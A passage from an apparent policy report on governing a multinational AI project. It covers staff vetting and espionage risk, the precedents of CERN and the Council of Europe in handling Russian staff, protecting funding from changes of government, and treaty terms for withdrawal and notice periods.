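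An AI project could promise secondees in advance that they may apply for a direct contract without their government's consent. Some governments would respond by lending only people they trust, or people with close family at home, so the promise does not make secondment safe for the most sensitive jobs.

Ordinary contracts give the project more control but can leave gaps. Kunst (2024) discusses an Irish man who worked for the EU's missions abroad and lost his case in the EU's Court of Justice in January 2024. She expects the ruling to affect thousands of mission staff and thinks it is bad for the EU institutions as well. A project that hires people in several countries should state in each contract which law and which court apply.

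Making staff international civil servants gives the strongest formal protection against divided loyalty, although they could still secretly obey instructions they are forbidden to take. The Council of Europe's *Legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) advises that a former member remains bound by the organisation's immunities only to the extent that it is still involved in the organisation's work. If a state left the AI project, a project official who went home to that state could not count on immunity if the police there questioned her about the project. The project should agree in advance to waive immunity for theft of secrets, so that a host state can prosecute.

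An organisation that is immune from national courts must give its staff another way to complain. A committee report of the Council of Europe (2017) argues that these staff need access to a tribunal, as other workers do.

The project should probably employ the people who handle weights, keys or several modules as international civil servants, and limit each secondee to a single module. Both groups should have fixed-term contracts that specify what happens if their country leaves.

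### Nationality or conduct

A project can respond to a hostile government by excluding all its citizens, or by judging each person on what they do and what they can access. Suppose F turns hostile and its citizens make up 250 of the 5,000 staff, in line with F's share of the budget.

| Measure | Spies found or removed | Spies missed | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 5,000 staff | 8 | 2 | 250 |
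| Remove all of F's citizens, if all ten spies are among them | 10 | 0 | 240 |
| Remove all of F's citizens, if five spies are among them | 5 | 5 | 245 |
| Check only F's citizens, if all ten spies are among them | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Check only F's citizens, if five spies are among them | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Removing everyone from F affects about as many innocent people as the general check. Checking only F's citizens flags far fewer innocent people, and if all ten spies are among those citizens, 40 per cent of the people flagged are guilty. This is an argument for using nationality to decide whom to examine first. Khan's case supports it, since he could not have seen the centrifuge papers if the Dutch had followed the rule on outsiders. Sometimes the project will have no choice about using nationality, as when the American order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

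The argument depends on knowing the spies' citizenship. Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union but was German by birth and later British. If F knew that the project closely vetted only F's citizens, F would have a strong reason to recruit citizens of other countries.

Suspicion of a whole group can also drive away people the project needs. The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter technology theft on China's behalf. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that the department brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent and that most ended in acquittals or hung juries. The department closed the programme in early 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

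*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the addresses on scientific papers to track Chinese-origin scientists and found a steady increase in moves back to China. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two thirds of those who moved went to China. Most still intended to stay in the United States, but in the accompanying survey of about 1,300 scientists, 61 per cent had thought of leaving and 45 per cent avoided applying for federal grants. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) adds that 72 per cent felt unsafe.

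These figures don't isolate the effect of the prosecutions. Departures were already rising, the pandemic disrupted careers, and people who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer the survey. Evidence from computer science is weaker still. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 American computer science professors of Chinese descent, found that nearly half had been in post for seven years or less, and takes this as a sign that older colleagues had left. But in any group that grows by 10 per cent a year, as this one did, about 49 per cent of members will be that new even if nobody leaves. The change in departures and the avoidance of grants are better reasons for concern that the prosecutions helped a government that wanted its researchers back.

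Judging people by conduct avoids much of this harm. Khan asked about work that was not his, took documents home and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. Curious or careless researchers often do such things too, so there would still be false alarms. But a manager can investigate by asking why someone wanted a file and checking the answer, while a suspicion based on place of birth cannot be tested this way. Limits on access matter more, because they work even if nobody can recognise a spy. If copying the weights requires two people from different countries, one disloyal employee cannot do it alone.

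A state can also threaten relatives at home to force an otherwise loyal person to cooperate. After Fuchs went to prison, Boris Davison took over much of his mathematical work at Harwell. TIME's *Positively Vet* notes that Davison's mother still lived in the Soviet Union and that the authorities cleared him twice. A rule against clearing anyone with relatives abroad would have excluded him, and in a six-country project it would exclude a large share of the staff.

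The project can make blackmail less useful by ensuring that no staff member can copy a model alone. Staff also need to be able to report a threat without losing their pay or career, or they will hide it. For the few people whose jobs involve serious risk, the project could offer to help close relatives move abroad before relations break down. It could not protect everyone's family, and some people will reasonably prefer a less sensitive job.

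### How CERN and the Council of Europe handled Russia's staff

When CERN ended cooperation with Russia, it excluded scientists by employer rather than nationality. Its governing council made the decision in June 2022, and the cooperation agreement expired on 30 November 2024. The resolution, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, applied to Russian institutes but not to Russian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere.

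Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion. Fewer than 500 remained by September 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024), and fewer than 350 by the end of November, according to Bluewin's *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). Most of the remaining scientists did not live in Geneva, but those who did would lose their visas along with their affiliation.

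Colleagues spent more than two years helping people find new employers. The laboratory gave priority to people who would be in danger if they returned, such as scientists who had signed statements against the Russian government, and to those it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Those who went back would still be listed as authors for a year, and about 100 doctoral students kept access to data for a year to finish their theses.

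CERN made one large exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, which has several hundred scientists involved at CERN. The institute counts as an international organisation with its own agreement. Existing work there can continue, but only with people already involved. Critics point out that Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees, and that the institute works with dozens of others under sanctions. An AI project should expect a departing member to look for a similar way to rejoin the work.

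Staff at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, had to be citizens of a member state when it expelled Russia in March 2022. According to the Council's *Termination of contracts of citizens of the Russian Federation* (2022), 98 employees had Russian citizenship that September, and 31 of them had no other. The Council let the fixed-term contracts of staff with only Russian citizenship run out, while dual nationals remained eligible for renewal. Having a second citizenship did not show whether Moscow could put pressure on them.

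The Council of Europe kept its permanent Russian staff after expelling Russia because dismissing them risked lawsuits, according to Pollez in *Council of Europe under scrutiny over remaining Russian staffers*. More than a year after the expulsion, over 40 Russians still worked there. The organisation moved some away from sensitive posts. Its members demanded an assessment of whether each Russian employee could come under outside pressure, and Latvia called the situation intolerable.

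Until January 2023, the staff rules allowed the Secretary General to dismiss permanent staff because their country had left, after weighing each case and with compensation. The rules that replaced them do not mention this ground for dismissal. If an AI project is to have this power, its staff rules have to include it from the start.

Ending contracts because of citizenship was lawful but hard on individuals. In the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal's *I. S. v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024), a Russian employee of the European Court of Human Rights complained of losing a French residence permit as well as the job, and feared prosecution in Russia. The Secretary General replied that only France could decide who might live there. The tribunal held that the citizenship rule applied each time someone signed a new contract. It had held the same in *Olga Orekhova and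 Others v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, a case brought by four Russian lawyers. An AI project that wants to keep good people after their country leaves should therefore state explicitly that staff need citizenship of a member country only at their first appointment.

### A procedure for departure day

CERN could take more than two years because its science was open and a few more months of access did little harm, but a member of an AI project could copy a model in an afternoon. If F turned hostile, the project could take the following steps.

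1. **Freeze access by role, within the first hour.** The project suspends F's citizens from jobs that involve weights, keys, experiment logs or the details of safeguards, on full pay and without accusing them of anything. Its secondees from F lose all access, whatever their citizenship. Other staff from F can keep working on less sensitive tasks. For two days nobody of any nationality may copy restricted files, because the spy may not come from F.

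2. **Hand over the work, over two weeks.** Each suspended person explains their tasks to a deputy from another country, in supervised meetings and without touching the systems. At CERN, the teams running the ATLAS detector spread the Russians' tasks and know-how among other institutes in the same way, but with far more time. F may recall its secondees the same day, so every sensitive job needs a trained deputy and written notes beforehand.

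3. **Ask each person whether they want to stay, within a month.** The project interviews them privately and reviews the risk case by case. It can then offer a new contract, with the old job or a less sensitive one, or help with finding work elsewhere.

4. **Secure residence for those who stay.** The agreements with host states should guarantee a residence and work permit for at least two years after a job ends because a country has left. Without such a clause, the project could offer someone a contract that they have no right to take up.

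5. **Hear appeals, within 30 days.** The panel should include nobody who took part in the original decision. The person keeps their pay while they wait, but their access stays frozen.

The last step should be quick. I. S. learned of the decision in April 2023 and lost the job at the end of August, but the tribunal did not rule until March 2024. The project should also hear people before it decides, as EU bodies must before they refuse to renew a contract, according to a list of rulings compiled by EIPA, a training institute for European officials. If an intelligence service refuses to show its evidence to the person concerned, a lawyer with a security clearance could examine it for them, though this would be less than a full hearing.

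Helping people to stay is cheap. About 9 per cent of CERN's original 1,000 Russian-affiliated scientists found a way to remain. The same share of F's 250 staff would be 23 people. At $1 million each a year, employing them would cost the project about as much as delaying its next model by a day and a half. Employing half of the 250 would cost about as much as a week's delay, and F would have to rebuild its own programme without them.

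The project also needs a rule for contact with staff who leave. After Khan returned to Pakistan, he wrote to people at Urenco and its contractors for more information, and he continued to visit the Netherlands. Since the remaining teams may still need technical answers, one office could pass technical questions in both directions and keep a record. Staff could still write to former colleagues about anything else.

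## Protecting commitments from a change of government

A member can turn against the project even without a dispute between states if its government loses an election to a party that thinks the money is wasted. If member A has the same election schedule as the United States, it will hold at least one presidential election and two congressional elections during the worked project's five years.

Under international law, a treaty binds a state regardless of who governs it, until the state withdraws as the treaty allows. But domestic law determines who can decide to withdraw and who must approve funding, and it often gives a new government a good deal of freedom.

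### Who can make a promise and who can end it

| American form | Who approves it | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | By giving notice under its terms, although some scholars dispute this |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in both houses | Probably by notice too, but the laws that carry it out stay in force until Congress repeals them |
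| Executive agreement | The president alone | By notice, without anyone else's consent |

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. According to Brookings' *Congress's control over treaty exit*, nineteenth-century presidents often asked Congress or the Senate to approve an exit, while later presidents increasingly acted alone. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that a president may leave a treaty even if Congress has forbidden it by statute. According to an article in Lawfare, the department also claimed a power to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which both houses of Congress had approved. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In 2002 a federal court ruled that a congressman's challenge to the American exit from a missile defence treaty raised a political question that judges could not resolve.

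The American forms therefore differ more in how hard they are to join than in how hard they are to leave. A treaty may still be easier for a later government to rejoin. In Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), the law professor Jean Galbraith argues that a president could rejoin the United Nations climate convention by relying again on the Senate's 1992 consent. She calls this route feasible but untested.

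None of the three forms guarantees money, and Congress approves most funding one year at a time. The space station agreement explicitly makes each partner's financial duties depend on the funds its legislature provides.

In Britain the government negotiates treaties and can usually leave them. Parliament has 21 sitting days to object before the government ratifies a treaty, but no general right to vote on leaving one. The government needs Parliament's consent if leaving would change domestic law, as the Supreme Court held in 2017 over Britain's exit from the European Union. But a British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so one election can replace both the government that made a commitment and the majority that might have defended it. Requiring Parliament's consent therefore protects a project less than requiring Congress's consent would.

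The European Union's spending plans change more slowly than a national government's. EU governments set spending ceilings unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent, for at least five years and in practice for seven. If the EU itself were a member of the project, an election in one country would change only one of 27 governments. But funding would still be at risk when a budget period ends. In 2007 the EU set up a body for 35 years to supply Europe's share of ITER, but it has to decide the body's funding again for each budget period. The current period ends in 2027, so an AI project that started that summer would depend on a new budget within months.

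### Two votes in June 1993

On 23 June 1993 the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the space station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas that would have been far more powerful than anything at CERN.

The Senate wanted to keep the Collider and had saved it from a similar House vote the year before. This time the House held to its vote, and Congress ended the project in October. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of the 87-kilometre tunnel. Congress set aside $640 million to close down the project.

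The station and the Collider differed in their foreign commitments and in how widely their benefits were spread across the United States. Europe, Japan and Canada had signed agreements on the station in 1988 and were building parts of it, so cancelling it would have broken promises to allies. The United States had hoped that other governments would pay about $1.7 billion towards the Collider, but it received few firm offers, and Japan, the most important candidate, never committed. The station's work also went to large NASA centres and contractors in several populous states. About 25 states had competed to host the Collider, and many of their politicians lost interest once Texas won. The Collider's managers placed contracts in other states too, but Texas had the most to gain.

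Cost also mattered. The estimate for the Collider had more than doubled, to about $11 billion. The station's costs had also grown, but President Clinton had just ordered a cheaper design. Money already spent did little to protect either project. NASA had spent several times as much on the station as had been spent on the Collider, and still came within one vote of losing it.

The margin was so narrow that any of these differences could have decided the station's fate, and 215 members voted to cancel it despite the foreign partners. In 1994, after Russia had joined, the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station. This suggests that the station's value to foreign policy helped, although the cheaper design may also have won votes. Four years later, the United States withdrew from ITER even though that project also had foreign partners.

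### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), followed a review he had begun eleven months earlier. Its stated legal basis is that review and the president's general authority under the Constitution and American law, and it cites no vote by Congress to leave the bodies. Trump directed agencies to act "as soon as possible".

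The order to leave 66 bodies had less legal effect than that number suggests. Galbraith points out that the order was an instruction to withdraw, not a formal withdrawal, and that most of the bodies were informal groups or offices inside the United Nations. The United States could leave some of them at once but had to give others notice. It could stop attending UN meetings, but it still owed its regular UN dues.

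The most important exit was from the climate convention, which the United States had joined with the Senate's consent. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and will leave a year later (United Nations, 2026). Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that it sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey, even though the notice period kept it legally a party to the convention.

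American funding had also fallen before the order. According to the Center for Global Development, core American funding for international organisations, mainly membership dues, was $4.0 billion for 74 organisations in the 2024 budget. The administration asked for $1.0 billion for 25 organisations in 2026. A project that waited for formal notice before preparing for a departure could therefore lose a year or more.

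ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that in January the United States also left the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, and on 28 September gave notice that it would leave a European anti-corruption group. Only Russia and Belarus had left that group before. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Gelles and Friedman expect them to have little power over climate policy while Trump is president. Some politicians and negotiators hope that a Democratic president elected in 2028 would bring the country back to the climate talks.

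### What each device would have changed

| Device | The Collider in 1993 | The withdrawals of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding | Might have saved it, because the House alone could not have taken the money back | Little, if the administration refused to spend the money |
| Money paid in advance | Would have kept construction going until the money ran out | Would have kept some bodies running for longer, without American participation |
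| Contracts enforceable in court | Raised the cost of closing it, but by much less than Congress saved | Little, because many of the bodies were forums or offices with few large contracts |
| Work spread across districts | Might have won votes, but about 65 members would have had to switch | Little, because the president acted without a vote |
| A law requiring consent to leave | Nothing, because Congress itself ended the project | Might have delayed the formal exit from the climate convention |

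**Multi-year funding** looks most useful when a legislature's two houses disagree. Under annual funding, the House could stop the Collider by refusing to approve the next payment. If Congress had already approved the whole sum, cancelling the funding would have required a new law, which the Senate could have blocked.

It also reduces the number of votes the project has to survive. Suppose that all six members of the worked project vote on their dues each year, and that each vote has a 2 per cent chance of failing. If the votes are unrelated, the chance that all 30 pass is

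*0.98<sup>30</sup> = 55 per cent*.

If each of the six countries votes once on five years' funding, the chance that all six votes pass is 89 per cent. A five-year vote would be harder to win than an annual one, but its chance of failing could rise to 9.6 per cent before annual votes became the better choice. Any refusal would also come before anyone had built a data centre.

But an approved budget only permits a government to spend the money. Galbraith notes that the Trump administration has often been willing to ignore its funding obligations. **Money paid in advance** avoids this problem because the project already holds it. If A left after two years, it would normally save $24 billion in dues, but only $16 billion if it had paid a year ahead. Few legislatures would pay for all five years at once, and the earlier the project failed, the more taxpayers would lose.

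Leicht suggests a related device for a coalition of middle powers, in which a member that left too early would lose the equity it had paid for. In the worked project, A pays $8 billion a year. If its shares are worth what it has paid for them, A would forfeit $8 billion by leaving after one year but save $32 billion. The two amounts become equal after two and a half years, and after four years A would forfeit $32 billion to save $8 billion. The penalty is therefore weakest at the start, when a new government has least reason to feel responsible for the project, and it would not deter a government that thinks the shares are worthless.

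**Contracts enforceable in court** give someone other than a foreign government a reason to object. If A's ministry of science ordered data centres from companies in A, those companies could sue in A's courts when a new government cancelled the order. In 1996 the US Supreme Court held that the government could owe damages after a new law had broken its contracts with savings banks. But courts usually award money rather than force a government to continue a project. American government contracts also tend to let the government cancel by paying the company's costs so far and little or none of its expected profit. The $640 million for closing the Collider was far less than the roughly $9 billion still needed to finish it.

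**Spreading the work across electoral districts** gives more legislators a reason to defend a project, but AI offers fewer jobs to spread. A data centre employs many people during construction and far fewer afterwards, and its neighbours may resent its electricity use. Leicht would spread his proposed project across several cities, but he also budgets $80 billion of its $500 billion for what he calls "a package of bribes". This money would fund cheaper electricity, grants to host regions and payments to people the project harms.

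The same 16 per cent of the worked project's budget would be $16 billion. A's departure would cost the others $83 billion, so if the payments did nothing but make A less likely to leave, they would have to reduce that chance by more than 19 percentage points to be worthwhile. Cheaper measures, such as paying for electricity lines that a host region needs anyway, seem easier to justify. Spreading the work too widely would also slow the project and add sites that need guarding.

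### The American law on leaving NATO

In 2023 Congress barred the president from suspending, ending or withdrawing from the NATO treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, this was the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a Senate-approved treaty. Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two main sponsors.

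Trump insists that he could withdraw the United States from NATO without Congress. In March 2026 the Republican leader of the Senate, John Thune, publicly disagreed, as Newsmax's *Thune Pushes Back on Trump's NATO Withdrawal Claim* (2026) reports. Trump said shortly afterwards that he was "absolutely" considering withdrawal, but by early October he had not withdrawn, and officials said they had no plans to.

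The law may have helped, but so may the one-year notice period and the alliance's support among Republicans. The law has not been tested in court. A second article in Lawfare explains that a president relying on powers the Constitution only implies has a weaker legal case if Congress has legislated against him. The Justice Department claims that the power to withdraw belongs to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the department's opinion binds neither the courts nor Congress, and that the law might make a court more willing to hear a challenge.

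A bill introduced in September 2026, the NATO Shield Act, would add more detailed protection. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, describes its main terms:

- The president must consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and explain the legal basis, reasons and expected consequences.
- Any step towards withdrawal ends after 30 days unless Congress approves it.
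- The government may not spend federal money on a withdrawal that Congress has not approved.
- Congress and the courts have fast procedures for dealing with the matter.

An AI project could copy the duty to explain and the fast court review. The ban on spending is less useful, because a government can abandon a joint project by spending nothing. Similarly, The Week's *Trump probably can't quit NATO but he can wreck it* describes how a president can weaken the alliance without leaving it, by making other members doubt that he would defend them.

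A consent law for an AI project should therefore cover acts that amount to leaving, such as withholding approved dues, recalling staff or refusing licences for the project's chips. It should require the legislature's consent before these acts take effect, because governments can act quickly. In June 2026, the American government needed only hours to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The law must allow some exception for emergencies, since a government that discovers a stolen key cannot wait for a debate, but an emergency order could expire after 30 days unless the legislature renewed it.

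Even a consent law cannot stop a determined legislature. Congress can repeal it, take back previously approved money and pay damages for broken contracts. If both houses and the president want to leave, the remaining protections are money already outside their control and what the country would lose by leaving. Multi-year funding and consent laws are useful mainly when part of the government still wants to stay.

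### Whether voters should be able to change their minds

A reasonable objection is that this sort of protection is undemocratic. A government that is about to lose an election could commit the country to five years of spending because its successor opposes it. The case against long commitments is unusually strong for AI, which may change more in two years than a particle accelerator does in twenty. Voters who accepted a research project might not accept a system that can attack computer networks or replace them at work. Leicht himself expects AI to become less popular as its effects spread, and doubts that every country will want to keep paying for something that frightens its people.

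Voters in the other countries have interests too. If country B's taxpayers build a data centre because country A has promised chips, A's next government harms them by withdrawing the promise. It seems fair for A to compensate them. Making A continue research that its voters consider dangerous is much harder to justify, so the project should protect commitments of money and supplies more firmly than plans to build a particular model.

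As a compromise, members could decide at scheduled reviews whether to continue, and leaving at a review would cost less than leaving between reviews. The longer the interval, the more a new government might have to pay for a policy it rejects. If A's government changed just after a review and reviews came every two years, A would owe up to $16 billion before the next one. Annual reviews would reduce that to $8 billion, but the project would again face the yearly votes that left the Collider vulnerable to cancellation.

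For the worked project, a two-year interval seems sensible because it is long enough to build and use much of a data centre, but shorter than the four years its chips last. A review should fall some months after A's presidential election, so that the new government has time to study the secret parts of the project and must then take responsibility for its choice. The six countries hold elections at different times, so the others may have to accept less convenient dates.

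Membership should continue unless a government acts to end it. If all six members had to renew and each had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of all six renewing would be only 74 per cent. Members should also be able to call an early review if tests find a dangerous new ability or if costs rise above an agreed limit. A government looking for an easy way to leave might exaggerate a test result, so staff from several countries should confirm the result first.

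## Writing the withdrawal, suspension and re-entry terms

A government that has the approvals its own law requires must still leave on the terms of the project's treaty. Forethought's draft has no article on withdrawal, so general treaty law would apply. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Even states that never ratified the convention accept much of it as customary law.

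| Article | Rule | Effect in the worked project if its treaty is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent | D needs the agreement of the other five |
| 56 | Without an exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least 12 months' notice | D claims an implied right to leave, and the others deny it |
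| 60 | After a serious breach, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty towards the offender if they all agree; a party that the breach specially affects may suspend its own dealings with the offender | D can protect its ally A by refusing to agree |
| 62 | A fundamental change that nobody foresaw justifies leaving only if the old circumstances were essential to the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do | Rapid progress in AI is a poor excuse, because everyone expects it |
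| 70 | Leaving ends a state's future duties but not the rights and debts it already has, unless the treaty provides otherwise | D owes its overdue dues, but the status of its copies and secrets is unclear |

Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to a treaty limiting AI if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That argument would be weaker for a joint project, because its members would have joined expecting competition.

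### What ITER, CERN and Intelsat agreed

The table compares the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (CERN, 1953) and Intelsat's withdrawal clause, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces as *Article XVI*.

| Term | ITER | CERN | Intelsat |
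|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | Ten years after the treaty took effect; never for the host | Seven years after the treaty took effect | Any time |
| Reason required | None | None | None |
| Membership ends | At the end of the next financial year | At the end of the next financial year | Three months after notice |
| Votes during notice | No special limit | No special limit | End when notice arrives |
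| Debts | Full share of construction; also a share of decommissioning if the member leaves during operation | No special rule | Share of capital commitments authorised before notice |
| Suspension | None | No vote once arrears exceed two years' dues | Automatic when a payment is three months late |
| Expulsion | None | By two-thirds of all members | By decision of the member states, after hearing the accused |

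The seven-year commitment at CERN that Petropoulos and colleagues cite ran from September 1954, when the convention took effect, not from the date each state joined. A state that joins today could give notice of withdrawal at once, unless CERN's council had set a minimum period for one of its programmes. ITER's ten years also run from the start of the treaty, so a state that joins late might never be bound by a minimum term. An AI project should count each member's minimum term from the date it joins.

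Governments have left Intelsat under its short notice period. For example, the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to a United Nations treaty record.

### How hard leaving should be

A state will hesitate to join a project it cannot leave, but if it can leave at short notice, its partners will be reluctant to build expensive data centres. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out of an AI agreement because their view of the risks may change quickly, and that a state with too little freedom is more likely to break the agreement. He cites a 2010 study of 86 international agreements by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, which supports easier exit as a way to attract members but does not measure how much they invest afterwards.

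Individual treaties offer only weak evidence on investment. After the United States left ITER's design phase, the partners wrote a treaty with a ten-year minimum term and a continuing duty to pay for construction. The United States still signed it, so strict terms do not always drive members away. The Paris climate agreement let members give notice after three years and leave a year later. Finke recounts that the United States left at the first opportunity, soon rejoined, and gave notice again four years later. It returned despite the easy exit terms, but its partners could not rely on it to remain a member.

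As a rough illustration, F would pay $5 billion over five years in the worked project, while A's departure would cost the others $83 billion. Each extra percentage point in A's chance of leaving therefore adds about $0.8 billion to their expected costs. If attracting F meant loosening the exit terms for every member, F's money would cover the added risk only if A's chance of leaving rose by less than six points. Giving F easier terms than A would be cheaper, and ITER's ban on withdrawal by the host is a precedent for treating members differently.

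The terms can also make exit harder as spending rises. Until the ITER treaty took effect, a separate arrangement let any party leave on 120 days' notice. An AI project could do the same until it ordered its first chips, and then start a **minimum term**. A two-year term would fit the review schedule that suited the worked project. The project could also follow CERN, which can set a minimum period and a spending limit for a single programme. A member could then leave one programme and remain in the others, which might satisfy a government that objected only to a model for cyber operations.

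ITER's absolute ban on the host leaving would be harder to copy. A, B and C, which host all the computing and pay 75 per cent of the budget, would probably refuse to join on those terms.

*Model provision: No member's withdrawal may take effect during its first two years of membership.*

The treaty must also settle the **permitted grounds** for withdrawal. Many arms control treaties allow a state to withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Because the state judges this for itself, the condition does little to prevent withdrawal, and it can lead to disputes over whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not recognise it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a departing state bound while it is at war, but a government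 fighting for survival would have little reason to obey this rule.

CERN, ITER and Intelsat do not require members to give a reason for withdrawing, which seems better for getting honest notice. The treaty could allow a faster exit for a few causes, such as a change to the project's purpose that the member voted against.

*Model provision: A member may withdraw without giving a reason, and may leave on three months' notice if the others change the project's purpose against its vote.*

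### How much notice to require

Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty that limits AI. He imagines an outside state that has just obtained enough chips to match the treaty's members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member would need to be out of the treaty within that time to stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods Koremenos and Nau studied, so most were longer.

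Article XV of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a departing state to spend twelve months helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI. The state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other states may still act against it later if credible evidence suggests that it is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

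Both periods suit agreements that restrain AI development, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. A state that leaves such an agreement becomes free to start dangerous work, whereas a state that leaves a joint laboratory has already been doing that work and can learn more with each further month of ordinary access. Disarmament would also be a strange condition for joining a laboratory. D would have to disable the equipment on which its main industry depends, C would have to give up data centres on its own soil, and neither could certify that its researchers had forgotten what they had learned.

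One reader commented online that the withdrawal terms in one of these drafts seemed "undercooked", and asked why a superpower would hand over power it could never take back. One of the drafters replied that the team had no particular relevant expertise and little confidence in the specific terms, which governments would negotiate at length. The drafter also expected few states to want to leave, because members would get chips to run existing models, while outsiders would get none or risk interference with their AI work.

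That reply is weaker for a joint project, because A sells the chips and D makes the machines that produce them, so the other members could not easily cut off supplies to either. The admission about expertise is fair, but it is also a reason to involve treaty lawyers before the members sign.

In the worked project, the main benefit of notice is that the remaining members can start looking for replacements while the departing member is still supplying them. The delay becomes

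*months to replace − months the project can run without it − months of notice*,

or zero if the result is negative. The next table keeps the departure at the end of the second year and changes only how early the member gives notice.

| Notice | Delay if D leaves | Total cost of D's departure | Delay if E leaves | Total cost of E's departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | $23 billion | 12 months | $13 billion |
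| 4 months | 14 months | $21 billion | 8 months | $11 billion |
| 12 months | 6 months | $17 billion | None | $7 billion |
| 18 months | None | $14 billion | None | $7 billion |

Twelve months removes all the delay from E's departure and two thirds of the delay from D's. It is a reasonable compromise, because a longer period would make it harder for a new government to carry out its policy. These reductions depend on the departing member continuing to supply the project, which a hostile one may not do.

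The remaining members also have to use the notice period to prepare. In the agreement on the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to several neighbours, *Part IX General and Final Provisions* requires twelve months' notice and obliges the other parties to call a conference as soon as notice is given, to work out the necessary changes to the agreement. An AI project's agreement should require the same.

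ITER's and CERN's rule, under which withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, is less suitable. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so a state that gives notice on 1 January stays for almost two more years, while one that gives notice on 31 December stays for one. A government that decides in January to leave therefore has a reason to delay its notice until December. Counting twelve months from the notice avoids this.

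A member might also give notice of withdrawal as a bargaining move and later cancel it. North Korea did this under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, ten years before it left. The right to cancel should expire soon after notice is given, because the other members start spending on replacements at once.

*Model provision: Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after written notice, which the member may cancel only during the first thirty days.*

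### Limiting access during the notice period

A year's notice gives the remaining members time to prepare, but it could also give the departing member a year to collect secrets. The treaty can avoid this by ending different rights and duties on different dates. Intelsat did so to a limited extent. A departing member lost its votes when its notice arrived but still had to pay its share of earlier commitments.

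Suppose that the worked project starts on 1 January 2028 and that D gives notice a year later, on good terms.

| Date | What happens | What D can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2029 | D loses its vote and its access to new training runs, code and experiment logs | The current model, as a controlled service |
| By 15 January | The others re-encrypt the weights and check what D's staff copied in the previous six months | The same service |
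| By 31 January | The others meet to replan the work; D's staff hand over any restricted tasks | The service and unrestricted work |
| By 31 March | D returns restricted documents and certifies that it has deleted its copies | The service and unrestricted work |
| By 30 September | D delivers six extra months of spare parts and trains engineers to service its machines | The service and unrestricted work |
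| 31 December 2029 | D's membership and regular dues end | Only what the exit terms allow, such as an older model |
| By 30 June 2030 | Independent valuers settle the property and debts, and both sides pay | No change |

Even with twelve months' notice, losing D would delay the project by six months. The extra parts would cover that gap and save up to $3 billion, less their price. The settlement comes last because valuing used chips and unfinished contracts takes time, and because D would have a reason to complete the earlier steps while it is still owed money.

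D may object to paying for research that it can no longer see. Intelsat's rule would address this objection by requiring D to pay its share of commitments made before it gave notice, while letting it refuse to fund new ones. D should also have a right to be heard on decisions that would raise its bill.

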